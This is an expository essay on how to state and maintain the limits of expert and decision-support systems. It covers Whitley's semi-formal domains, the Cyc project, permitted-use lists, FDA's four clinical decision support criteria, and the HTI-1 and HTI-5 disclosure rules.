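Changes in the world can have the same effect on a system that everyone once understood. Whitley gives an example of an ordinary database whose designers make sure that a company won't lose a warehouse's address when the last item leaves the shelves. Then the company stops storing parts and has suppliers deliver them directly, an arrangement the database has no way to represent.

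### Whitley's three remedies

Whitley calls a subject semi-formal if it combines a fixed structure with terms that people have to interpret. Law is his clearest example. A statute may set out exactly what follows if a person acted reasonably, but somebody still has to judge whether they did. He thinks most expert systems work in semi-formal subjects, including many whose designers believe otherwise.

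He built an expert-system shell, a program with an empty knowledge base for others to fill, and used it to try three remedies.

The first method was to convert every clause into a standard form, so that the program would recognise the same idea in different words. "The computer is switched on" and "someone has switched on the computer" would both become the relation *switched-on* applied to an electrical device. Whitley tried this on a small knowledge base about using information systems to gain an advantage over competitors. The software worked, but he abandoned the method because he could not find sensible categories for the contents. He had to classify the "resources" in "the resources required can be specified" as an object, and so many other things became objects that the category distinguished very little. The choice of category also depended on who made it and when.

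Whitley explains the failure by distinguishing synthetic problems from organic ones. Synthetic problems concern things like machines, whose designers have already decided that a certain wheel belongs to the drive mechanism. Organic problems concern business practices and social categories, which grow out of dealings between many people with different purposes. Someone documenting the limits of a system that advises on pumps can take the terms from the manufacturer's parts list, but for a system that assesses "families" or "employment", the writer has to choose among several meanings already in use.

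The second remedy was to attach an explanation, or prompt, to each question. Ashwajit Singh used the shell to build a program that helped people with no experience of tax law file income tax returns in India. It asked simplified questions, and users could call up the text of the legislation behind them. One prompt explained that a 60-day threshold became 90 days for an Indian citizen living abroad who came on a visit.

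The prompts were most useful to people whose circumstances resembled those the designers had in mind. Whitley considers a user who left India to do voluntary work and reads in a prompt that leaving for employment might alter his residential status. He can learn from the prompt what the designers meant, but not whether he is covered.

For the third remedy, Whitley linked the explanations, as on a modern website, so that users could compare their understanding of a term with related terms. His example is a form that asks for the user's race. A user with both American Indian and Hispanic ancestors doesn't know which of five categories to choose. She follows a link from the official definitions to a page on skin colour, which might also tell her which category takes precedence.

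This puts information about the boundary in front of users when they need it, which is an improvement on a separate document. However, the example is hypothetical and does not show how often real users would find the right page. The links also lead only to interpretations that the developers thought of, so the voluntary worker gets an answer only if somebody wrote a page on voluntary work.

### Lenat's answer

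Douglas Lenat, another AI researcher, agreed that expert systems failed because they lacked background knowledge, but he thought that people could write it down. His examples included a skin disease program that diagnoses measles when given a description of a rusty car, and a loan program that approves a teenager who claims to have held the same job for twenty years. A person would catch both mistakes without training in medicine or lending. Lenat wanted to give programs the same general knowledge to use when their specialist rules did not cover a case.

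Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Its staff wrote, in formal logic, facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that people stop buying things once they die. He hoped that the program would eventually have enough of these facts to learn the rest by reading.

Cyc's builders soon had to divide the knowledge base into "microtheories", each a context with its own assumptions. For example, "there are no vampires" is true in a microtheory about the real world but not in one about fiction, where Dracula is a vampire. The division was sensible engineering, but it also partly supported Winograd's view, because it meant that even common-sense statements are true only under certain background assumptions.

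Cycorp, the company that took over the project, found commercial and government customers and kept adding to the knowledge base, which held tens of millions of statements when Lenat died in 2023. But the project did not reach its original goal, and most AI researchers now regard it as a warning about trying to encode common sense by hand. Its defenders still value being able to inspect each step of its reasoning.

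Language models have since learned much everyday knowledge from text, and a current one would very probably mention fluids for a cholera patient. This counts against the view that a machine could never have such knowledge. It fits fairly well with the claim that people cannot list this knowledge, since nobody listed it for the models. Their limits still need to be stated, because language models also give confident wrong answers, and it is harder to predict where they will do so than it was with MYCIN.

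### Listing what is permitted instead

The three-step argument defeats any claim to have listed all the exclusions. But an organisation can instead list the cases in which people may use the system and prohibit all other uses. The designers then only have to describe the ordinary cases they tested, rather than foresee every strange one.

For example, suppose the exclusion list for Singh's tax program has one entry, "Do not use if you left India for employment," and the alternative is a permitted-use list that reads, "Use only if you spent the whole tax year in India and your only income was a salary from one employer." Both lists, and the cases below, are invented.

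| Case | Exclusion list | Permitted-use list |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer who spent six months abroad | Accepts | Refuses |
| An employee whose employer also provides a free flat, and who thinks of it as part of the salary | Accepts | Accepts |
| An ordinary employee, after a change in the tax rates | Accepts | Accepts |

The permitted-use list handles the volunteer correctly even though its writer never thought about voluntary work. In this respect it escapes the argument.

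The second case gets through because somebody has to decide whether a case fits the description, and "salary" is open to interpretation. A cautious organisation can reduce this problem by refusing every doubtful case, without settling exactly what counts as salary. Whitley cites the philosopher John Searle's point that people who recognise a borderline case have understood the concept. An employee who wonders whether the flat counts as salary can therefore stop there, but the rule doesn't help if the question never occurs to them.

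In the third case, the taxpayer still meets every condition on the list, but the rules in the program are out of date. A permitted-use list therefore needs an expiry date or a named event that suspends it, such as a new tax law. In a fourth kind of case, something matters that neither the list nor the program records, such as sand in a pump's supposedly clean water.

Testing can put an upper bound on how often unlisted conditions cause errors, without anyone having to name the conditions. If an organisation takes a random sample of 300 permitted cases from its own work, has the answers independently checked, and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). The sample includes hidden conditions in proportion to how often they occurred in the period sampled. This is a strong reply to the view that unlisted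 conditions make written limits worthless. But the test does not cover a condition that first arises the following year, and an error rate of 1 per cent may be far too high if an error could kill someone.

Permitted-use lists also have drawbacks. The tax list above would exclude anyone with a second job or a savings account that pays interest, and those people probably need more help than the ones it covers. Staff under pressure may start to interpret the entries too broadly. The method works best for Whitley's synthetic problems, where an instrument or a register can show whether a case is on the list. The geofence that confines an unmanned aircraft is close to ideal because it depends only on position. A list for deciding welfare claims would have to use words whose meaning is often the point in dispute.

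Even if the limits cannot be fully written in advance, a narrow list of permitted uses reduces surprises. Some will still occur within those uses, and the organisation needs a way to find them.

### What its holders recommend

Some of the practical advice is about choosing suitable applications before anyone lists a system's limits, since an organisation that turns down an unsuitable application has no need to write limits for it. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) reviewed actual projects and proposed guidelines for making this choice, because they thought expectations had become unrealistic. *Development of the Expert System Domain Advisor and Analysis Tool* (Arndt, 1991), a thesis published by a US Air Force laboratory, describes a tool for judging whether an expert system suits a given field.

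Whitley wants a system to support people's judgement once it is in use. He criticises designs in which the program directs the whole task and the user only collects data and carries out instructions, because such users get almost no help when the program follows the wrong line of reasoning. He borrows an alternative from the engineer Mike Cooley, in which the computer does the routine calculations and the dangerous work, and people keep the creative tasks so that they still have the skill to take over when something unforeseen happens. Cooley's example is a factory without workers, where every part depends on precise timing and one breakdown can disrupt all the rest.

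Like MYCIN, Whitley's shell can display the rule behind a conclusion. It also lets the user look up conclusions that the program could have reached but didn't, which is useful because a missing answer can be as suspicious as a wrong one. People also need a way to report surprises. If they notice trouble before they can describe it, the reporting system should accept "this doesn't look right" without asking for a fault code. Many of these reports will be false alarms, and somebody needs time to read them.

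The last recommendation is to revise the limits as reports come in, which is easier if the designers recorded their reasons. Whitley describes COED, a program that stores software designers' conversations about their design choices so that later maintainers can find the reasons for them. A statement of limits could likewise record the reason for each entry. If the tax program's list noted that one entry depended on the 90-day rule, the organisation could suspend that entry on the day the number changed, without waiting for a wrong return.

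## The view that a qualified person who can check the reasoning is the safeguard

A physician who reads MYCIN's advice for the cholera patient can see that he is losing fluid, knows that this can kill him, and can order a drip whatever the program recommends. She doesn't need a list of the program's limits to do this. People who hold the third view expect most errors outside a system's domain to be noticed this way. They think written limits help, but they rely mainly on a qualified person who sees the reasons for each recommendation and is free to reject it.

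The physician has more facts than the system because she has examined the patient, read the notes and perhaps spoken to the family. She also has ordinary knowledge about illness that nobody thought to put into rules. This is a good answer to the argument that designers cannot list every exception in advance, because she only has to recognise one when she meets it.

How much a physician's review protects patients depends on whether she knows what the program lacks. Suppose a program makes ten bad recommendations. Eight are bad for reasons any physician knows, such as the danger of dehydration, and two because of a drug interaction few have heard of. A careful physician can catch up to eight. If the numbers are reversed, she can catch at most two. Much of the argument over this safeguard is about which case is closer to the truth.

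### Competent human intervention

In the United States, medical regulation has relied on this idea for almost forty years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft policy on computer products in 1987. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the draft exempted several kinds of software from registration and from notification before sale, including general-purpose products, programs that practitioners wrote for their own practice, and products that "provide opportunity for competent human intervention". Suppliers of programs that excluded such intervention had to notify the FDA before selling them. The FDA repeated the policy in a 1989 draft.

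*Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes a longer version of the FDA's wording, which covers expert systems "intended to involve competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs". The FDA's example was a system whose output a clinician could check and interpret using her own judgement and experience.

The difference between the wordings could matter, because a program gives an opportunity for intervention whenever it waits for someone to click "OK", while a supplier who intends to involve a competent person must expect that person to do something. Neither wording requires the program to show its reasoning, so a clinician could intervene competently just by comparing its answer with her own opinion.

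### The four criteria

Congress added the missing requirement in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the Act. Software falls outside the definition only if its supplier intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system of sensors.
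2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

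The fourth criterion comes closest to stating the third view as law. But it concerns the supplier's intention, so a supplier can meet it even if busy physicians never look at the basis for a recommendation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies the same weakness in European device law, which uses the software's intended purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving it, although the software's actual influence depends on how people behave.

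*Where Does Responsibility Lie?* lists the three conditions under which Australia's regulator has exempted decision-support software from registration since 2021. The software must only support or provide recommendations to a health professional, must not process images or signals from other devices, and must not be meant to replace clinical judgement. None of these conditions requires the supplier to show the basis of the advice. The article also points out that the clinician's independent role helps to shield developers from regulators. Suppliers therefore have a reason to call their products advisory whether or not anyone can check the advice.

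### From the first drafts to January 2026

FDA tried several times to explain the fourth criterion. *Genetic database software as medical devices* reports that in a draft issued after the Act, FDA proposed to exempt software only if its users could have worked out the same advice themselves. In September 2019, FDA published a document that divided decision support into device and non-device software and took account of risk. *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices* presents this as a response to complaints that it was unclear which software the Act exempted and that the requirements did not always match the risk.

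FDA issued final guidance in 2022. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions with arguably no basis in the statute and so held back new products. FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger considered the changes more than minor, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called them incremental. FDA replaced the guidance again on 29 January.

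The rules FDA kept for urgent decisions matter most to the third view, because a clinician with no time to check a recommendation is a poor safeguard. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warned that time-critical use could still bring a product under FDA oversight, and the text of 29 January confirms this. FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task meets the fourth criterion, since the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when judging whether independent review is possible. Its reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which it says increases when people have to act urgently.

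FDA describes the change of 29 January as a minor correction that deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making. The deleted words probably concerned the third criterion, because FDA's three-part interpretation of that criterion does not mention time. Urgency still affects some of the examples under that criterion. FDA would not regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

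### A warning about digoxin

Digoxin is a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. Suppose a hospital's prescribing program has one rule, which shows a warning when a prescriber orders digoxin and the patient's latest potassium result is below the laboratory's normal range. FDA gives almost exactly this function as an example of software that is not a device, provided it also meets the fourth criterion, which this rule does.

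1. It reads a figure that the laboratory has already reported, so it does not process a signal.
2. A laboratory result in a patient's record is medical information. One of FDA's own illustrations is a potassium level of 4.0 mmol/L.
3. The warning goes to a prescriber, who can cancel the order, change it or go ahead.
4. The warning shows the result, its date, the normal range and a published source on the interaction, and the prescriber has time to look at them.

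Fairly small changes would turn the program into a regulated device.

| Change to the program | Criterion it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It works out the potassium level from the laboratory instrument's electrical signal | 1 | It processes a signal from a test device |
| It sends the warning to the patient instead of the prescriber | 3 | No professional receives the advice |
| It estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates an antidote for patients at high risk | 3 or 4 | It gives a specific directive for an urgent decision |
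| It shows the warning without the potassium result or the source | 4 | The prescriber cannot review the basis |

The antidote program is one of FDA's own examples, and the other rows apply its reasoning to the same rule. A designer could write the antidote program as three or four if-then rules that use only symptoms, an earlier diagnosis and a blood level from the patient's record. A physician would have to order the antidote, yet FDA regulates the program, as it does an alarm for sepsis or stroke. So even under rules built on professional judgement, a program isn't exempt from regulation just because a professional makes the final decision.

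MYCIN would probably be a regulated device today, even though its explanation facility was unusually good. FDA normally considers that a specific directive fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. In MYCIN's trial, however, the eight specialists split evenly between two treatments for the meningococcal case. The designers could make the program list both treatments, but they could not make the decision less urgent, since bacterial meningitis can kill within a day and physicians have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the cause.

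### What the supplier should disclose

A professional can review the basis of a recommendation only if the supplier provides it. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give:

- the intended use, including which professionals will use the software and for which patients
- the inputs it needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including their general approach, such as an expert panel or a statistical model
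- enough detail about the data for a clinician to judge whether they represent her own patients
- the results of clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely
- with each recommendation, the relevant facts about the patient and any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

FDA also asks suppliers to identify their sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version, and to put the information that matters most for the decision first. It asks for this background even when the software is complex or proprietary. The list is a recommendation, so a supplier may use another approach that allows independent review.

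Most of these items would go on a one-page statement of limits like the one for the pump adviser. The main thing missing is a list of errors that the system must never make. This fits the third view, which relies on the clinician to stop such errors, but it leaves a hospital without anything that a second program could check automatically.

Two of FDA's examples show that whether software counts as a medical device can depend on what its supplier discloses, even if the treatments it lists are equally good. In both, the software uses a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies, then returns a prioritized list of treatments. One program, for cancer, gives the clinician the full study reports, summarizes how strong each study is, identifies the studies that most closely match the patient, and is not a device. The other, for depression, is a device because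 its supplier withholds the full reports and does not identify the closest studies.

A large dataset does not make up for information the clinician lacks. FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which its developers trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. FDA also considers this program a device, because the clinician cannot tell which facts it takes from the record, whether the developers kept their training and validation cases separate, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

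Software that meets all four criteria is legally not a device, so FDA does not review these disclosures before the supplier sells it. The hospital has to check them itself, although separate federal rules have also addressed decision support in health-record software.

### What a trace of rules can and cannot reveal

A physician cannot learn from general information about a program why it recommended a treatment for a particular patient. In a rule-based system, she can find the reason through an explanation facility like MYCIN's. In the usual design, as Rushby describes it, the knowledge engineer writes a justification for each rule in ordinary language, and the system assembles a trace from the rules it applied in reaching its answer.

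A trace helps a physician find mistakes in what the system used. She may see that somebody entered the wrong site for a culture, or that MYCIN labeled an organism "known" on weak evidence. She may also disagree with a rule once she reads it. Many computer systems do not allow even this much checking.

But the trace only justifies the answer. Rushby cites Bell's point that a user's confidence may depend on knowing which information the system did not use. If the system ignored a fact that seems important to the user, or used it without any effect on the outcome, its knowledge base may have a gap. Rushby found that the explanation facilities of his time did not provide this warning.

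An expert system might recommend a dose of digoxin but have no rule about the kidneys, which remove most of the drug from the body. For a patient with failing kidneys, its trace might read: "Irregular heart rhythm, so digoxin is suitable. Weight 70 kg, so standard dose. Potassium normal, so no warning." A physician could check every line and find nothing wrong, but the dose would let the drug build up to a dangerous level. If the screen also showed "Not used: kidney function", she would probably stop.

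It isn't obvious how a designer could produce that extra line. A hospital record may contain hundreds of facts that no rule mentions, and kidney function would be easy to miss in a full list. To select the relevant facts, the program needs some of the knowledge it lacks. As a partial solution, the domain expert could name a dozen facts that physicians normally consider before prescribing the drug, whether or not any rule uses them, and the program could list those it did not use. This is easier than writing more rules because the expert only has to know that kidney function matters, not exactly how it should change the dose. The list would still omit any fact the expert forgot to name.

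The program can test the influence of any fact its rules use by running the case again with a different value. If the recommended dose stays the same at every possible potassium level, the physician learns that potassium affects only the warning.

FDA's recommendations cover part of the problem. In its kidney failure example, the program alerts the clinician if any expected information was missing from the record. But the designers decide what information to expect, so such an alert would not reveal that a digoxin adviser had no rule about the kidneys. FDA also says that the inputs to a program's recommendation should not omit material information, which helps only if the supplier knows what is material.

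The absence of a warning is even harder to check, because no rule fired and so there is no trace to read. If the digoxin program shows no warning, the patient's potassium may be normal, there may be no recent result, or the rule may have failed to recognise a brand name for the drug. The designer could make the program display "potassium checked, normal" on every digoxin order, but prescribers would soon stop reading it.

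Rushby thought the rules themselves were a problem, not just the explanation facility. He compared if-then rules to assembly language, the low-level notation for instructing a machine, because they suit efficient use better than scrutiny. He wanted designers to build an explicit model of the subject first and derive the rules from it, so that the system could give causal explanations. A model of how the body absorbs and removes digoxin would have to include some route out of the body, and a reviewer could tell more easily from the model than from a long list of rules that the kidneys were missing. Rushby admitted that there seemed little prospect of going beyond rules in subjects like medical diagnosis, where even experts' knowledge is fairly superficial.

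### When the adviser knows more than the user

People tend to consult a system about what they know least. A physician is most likely to need MYCIN when unsure how to treat meningitis, and that same uncertainty makes it hard to tell when MYCIN is wrong. The medical student in the trial, who did far worse than MYCIN, had the most to gain from following the program and was probably the least able to spot its mistakes.

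FDA's early draft required that a clinician be able to reach the software's recommendation on her own. Such a clinician can check the recommendation, but she has little reason to ask for it except to save time. The present guidance requires only that she can review the basis for it. It also defines health care professionals broadly, to include pharmacists, social workers and technologists as well as physicians. A professional licence does not show that its holder can judge a particular recommendation. In its examples of acceptable software, FDA therefore adds that the intended professional should have enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind the advice.

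*The wizard behind the curtain* rejects the comparison between consulting an expert system and consulting a book. A physician can read a book and work out what it means for her patient, whereas an expert system does that work for her and generally does not show her how. This objection is strong when the program displays only its answer, but weaker when she can read the rules. It applies more strongly to newer AI systems, and *Genetic database software as medical devices* cites the concern that FDA's exemption means less as algorithms become too complex for reviewers to second-guess.

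Designers who rely on independent review can reply that checking a recommendation is often easier than producing it. FDA's kidney-failure program names the practice guideline it follows and describes how the patient's facts match the criteria for each treatment. A family doctor who could not have recalled that guideline can still read the relevant passage and see whether the patient meets the criteria. She may also know that the patient lives alone or has refused the treatment before, and she can consider this without being a kidney specialist.

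People also use these systems when they already have the relevant knowledge. A prescriber may know that low potassium makes digoxin dangerous but not have looked at the patient's potassium result. If the system warns her, she can verify the warning in seconds. Many of FDA's examples of non-device software are of this kind, including alerts about allergies, duplicate tests and overdue screening.

This safeguard works best when the rules come from published documents. Many of MYCIN's rules came from the judgement of a few specialists. A physician who doubts the .8 certainty factor in Shortliffe's rule about gram-negative rods can display the rule, but she has only her own opinion to compare it with, not a guideline. Expert systems were originally meant to make scarce expertise available to people who didn't have it, and independent review is weakest when they are used that way.

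In a footnote, Rushby reports "folk lore" that users of decision aids either rely on them completely or ignore them. He calls the aids in the first case "effectively autonomous systems with a human actuator". He offers no data, and experiments on whether people catch a system's errors have had more mixed results. But he draws a useful conclusion about testing, that an aid's value depends on whether it helps the user do the job, not only on whether its advice is accurate.

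A hospital that relies on its physicians as the safeguard should therefore test them together with the program. It could give them a set of past cases, insert some wrong recommendations, and count how many of those the physicians reject and how many correct recommendations they reject by mistake. The FDA likewise says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation.

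The hospital also has to provide enough time for the review. Suppose a pharmacist receives 200 warnings in an eight-hour shift and needs three minutes to review the basis of each. The reviews alone would take ten hours, and she has other work to do. Better explanations might shorten each review somewhat, but the hospital would probably still have to cut the number of warnings or hire a second pharmacist.

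## Whether written limits are complete, current and read

A pharmacist with 200 warnings to review has no time to study the supplier's document about the program that produced them, so the hospital depends on someone having read it earlier, perhaps when deciding whether to buy the program. Even then, the document protects patients only if it includes the relevant limit and describes that limit accurately for the program's current rules and the hospital's current patients. A supplier may accurately describe every exclusion of version 4 while the hospital runs version 6, or keep the document up to date for years without anyone at the hospital opening it.

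### What suppliers have had to disclose

The model card is the best-known template for documenting a system's limits. Researchers, mostly at Google, proposed it in 2019, with headings such as intended use and limitations. Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, treats model cards as only a partial statement of where a system applies and fails.

American regulators made a version of the model card compulsory for health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. ONC finalised its Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability rule (HTI-1) in late 2023. From January 2025, the rule required developers that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with certified software to show users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes.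 The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an essay by the company founder Michael Craige, groups the attributes under nine headings.

| Heading | What a hospital could look up |
|---|---|
| Intervention details | Who built the tool, who paid for it and what it produces |
| Purpose | The intended use, patients and users |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | Uses the developer warns against, known risks and limits |
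| Development inputs | The data behind the tool |
| Fairness process | How the developer looked for unfair results |
| External validation | How the tool did on data from elsewhere |
| Performance measures | How accurate the tool is |
| Ongoing maintenance | How the developer monitors the tool |
| Update schedule | When the developer will update and recheck it |

The heading on out-of-scope use comes closest to a list of exclusions, but it includes only the warnings the developer thought to give. None of the nine headings is specifically for untested uses. If a developer never tested a sepsis alert on children, a hospital would have to infer that from the validation entries.

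Most expert systems did not have to provide this information. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of a predictive tool, which covers only software that derives relationships "from training data". Rules that a specialist wrote by hand came under a separate category, "evidence-based" interventions, with a shorter list of attributes. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), that list consisted of a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, the release and revision dates, and whether the rule used certain demographic, social or health-status data. So a supplier of hand-written rules never had to tell a hospital where not to use them. This is tolerable when the citation leads to a published guideline with its own exclusions, but a citation is much less useful for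 rules like many of MYCIN's, which had no guideline behind them.

### How much they leave out

A form can have the right headings and still lack useful entries. An essay in The Regulatory Review mentions a 2025 analysis of the public summaries that manufacturers file when they seek FDA clearance for AI devices. Most of the summaries lacked details of the study design, the sample size and the patients' demographics. The essay doesn't give the number of summaries analysed or the exact share that lacked these details, so it supports only a rough conclusion. The omissions are still serious, because a hospital buying a device needs these details to judge how reliable an accuracy figure is and whether it applies to the hospital's own patients. The manufacturer may have given FDA more than it published, but a hospital relying on the public summary wouldn't see it.

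There are firmer numbers for agent skills, a newer kind of document. An agent skill is a folder that gives an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) instructions for one type of task, such as validating a laboratory method. The agent has a short description of each skill and opens the full instruction file when a task seems to need it. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a library of 163 skills that their company, K-Dense, maintains. They sorted the section headings in all the instruction files by keyword.

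| Content of the instruction file | Files, of 163 |
|---|---|
| A version number | 163 (100%) |
| A procedure or decision rule | 126 (77%) |
| A section on when the skill applies | 104 (64%) |
| Validation checks or caveats | 84 (52%) |

The keyword method misses caveats that appear under an unexpected heading. It also counts any section with the right heading, whether or not the text beneath it states a real limit. The 84 files counted have a section for caveats, but the number with good caveats could be higher or lower. A section on when a skill applies isn't a statement of limits, because it mainly helps the agent pick the right file. It may list many situations that call for the procedure and none in which it fails.

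The percentages don't apply to expert systems. K-Dense usually starts a file from a language model's draft, which its staff then review, and a program always loads the file once it has selected the skill, whereas an inference engine never reads the documentation of its own rules. Procedures are probably still more common than caveats in expert-system documentation, because people who write down how to do a job have the steps in mind and must make a separate effort to think of cases where those steps go wrong. Expert-system developers were not obviously better at this, since many of the projects that French and colleagues describe had no documented requirements.

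### Telling a limit from a disclaimer

A limits section that contains only "use with clinical judgement" will get full marks in an audit that counts headings. Shintani proposes grading the content instead. The proposal concerns work that people produce with AI, mainly in education and research, but that work may be a set of rules, so the proposal fits expert systems fairly well.

Under this proposal, whoever releases the product supplies a validity-domain statement. At a minimum, it gives the intended purpose, main assumptions, intended users, major exclusions and the main reason those exclusions matter. Including the reason is valuable because a physician who reads "not for children" may think the supplier is being cautious about liability, but she will probably take "not for children, because every test patient was an adult" more seriously.

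The statement comes with a separate failure and escalation rule. The rule lists known ways the product fails and the warning signs a user could observe, sets thresholds for suspending use, and gives the route to a human reviewer. Reviewers then grade the statement and the rule together from 0 to 4. The examples here are invented and concern a program that recommends antibiotics.

| Score | What the documents contain | Example |
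|---|---|---|
| 0 | No scope or failure conditions | (blank) |
| 1 | A warning too vague to guide use | "Use with clinical judgement." |
| 2 | Some limits, with gaps in the boundaries or in the rule for calling a human | "Not for children." |
| 3 | An explicit statement and failure rule for the declared use | "For physicians treating adults with suspected meningitis. Assumes this year's resistance figures. Not for children, because every test patient was an adult. If a laboratory result contradicts the advice, disregard it and call the infectious-disease service." |
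| 4 | The same in exemplary detail, with evidence from tests meant to make the product fail | The entry above, plus results from 40 cases that specialists chose because they expected errors |

A product must score at least 3 on this scale to comply, however well it does on the other six. When the evidence is missing or ambiguous, reviewers give the lower score. The one-page statement for the pump adviser would probably get only a 2, despite its exact figures, because it doesn't say when to stop using the adviser or whom to call.

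Shintani describes the thresholds as provisional and does not claim that the scores predict anything. To validate the scale, someone would have to show that independent reviewers give the same statement the same score, and then that users of products with high scores make fewer mistakes. Until then, the scale is most useful as a checklist, which a buyer can at least use to send back anything that scores 1.

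### The argument over HTI-5

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the source attributes, less than a year after developers began supplying them. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal, HTI-5, also covered many other aspects of health-record software and drew more than 6,400 comments. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements for decision support unchanged. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

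ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026, to take effect on 28 December. The rule removes 14 certification criteria, down from the 34 first proposed, but it still abolishes the attributes. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that this applies to both predictive and evidence-based tools, and that the rule also removes the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC has left open the possibility of returning to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6.

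Part of ONC's case is that clinicians didn't use the information. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, this is based on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with it. Developers bore the cost of the requirement, so they are not neutral. But they are probably right about clinicians, because Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the rule, agrees that few clinicians read the attributes at the bedside.

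The post argues that the attributes were mainly for the committees that choose a hospital's software and check on it afterwards, rather than for clinicians. The Regulatory Review made the same argument before ONC decided. A committee could compare two suppliers under the same headings and later check a tool's performance against what the supplier had promised. Committee use seems a better description than clinician use of what a hospital would do with 31 facts about a sepsis alert. However, neither piece gives a figure for how many committees used the attributes this way, and most had little time to start.

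Opponents also say that ONC has moved the work from developers to hospitals. Whether this increases the total work depends on how many hospitals want the information. Suppose a developer needs 100 hours to document a tool for all its customers, and each hospital would otherwise need five hours to get the same facts by asking. The standard document then saves work only if more than 20 hospitals would have asked. Either way, hospitals are unlikely to be compensated through lower prices. As The Legal 500 points out, ONC assumes in its own analysis that developers will invest their savings in innovation instead.

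ONC's remaining reason is that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. This is weak for the kind of software in question. FDA doesn't review programs that meet its four criteria for decision support, and a rule about discrimination does not oblige a supplier to describe where a tool is inaccurate. The strongest point in ONC's favour may be that hospitals can still demand the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to do this, and to demand it again with every update. A large hospital group has the lawyers and the bargaining power for that. A small rural hospital often has to take the supplier's standard terms. (In the European Union, suppliers of high-risk systems will owe their customers written instructions by law.)

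### Whether reading changes anything

Better evidence about who reads the documentation would not be hard to collect. HTI-1 let developers put the attributes behind a link, and software can record who opens it, so a developer could publish how often clinicians and committee members each opened the page. The total alone would be a poor measure of the page's value, because one committee member who reads it and turns down an unsuitable tool may protect more patients than many clinicians who glance at it.

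Opening a page is also some way from acting on it. To find out whether a statement of limits changes decisions, a hospital could extend the test in which physicians judge past cases with some wrong recommendations among them:

1. Divide a group of physicians into two at random, and give only one half the statement for a decision-support program.
2. Show everyone the same 20 past cases with the program's recommendations. In five of them, the patient lies outside the domain of competence and the recommendation is wrong.
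3. Count how many of the five wrong recommendations and how many of the 15 good ones each half rejects.
4. Repeat the exercise with new cases three months later, without handing out the statement again.

The count of rejected good recommendations matters because a long list of warnings might make people distrust everything the program recommends. They would then reject more of the bad advice without having learned where the limits are. The last step tests whether people still remember the limits after three months. If the benefit has gone by then, the hospital should probably show each limit on the screen when it applies, or build it into a check that withholds the recommendation.

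A similar experiment would work for committees. The hospital could ask several committees to judge the same product, include a relevant exclusion in only half of their files, and see whether it affected their decisions to buy.

### Keeping the statement true

A version number is the easiest part of maintenance, and it is the only item in the table that every file in the K-Dense library has. Kassis and colleagues note that recording the version shows which instructions were available, but not whether they were correct or up to date. A file that nobody has edited can still become outdated as standards, databases and other software change. At least one file also carries the date of its last review, which gives readers some idea of how far to trust it.

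For an expert system, the number needs test results behind it. Suppose the antibiotic program gave acceptable advice in 372 of 400 test cases, or 93 per cent, and the supplier then alters one rule. A rule-based program normally gives the same answer to the same input until somebody changes its rules or data. The supplier can therefore rerun all 400 cases automatically and ask a specialist to look only at the answers that differ. Say there are 20:

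- in 12, the new answer is acceptable and the old one wasn't
- in 3, the old answer was acceptable and the new one isn't
- in 5, both answers are acceptable.

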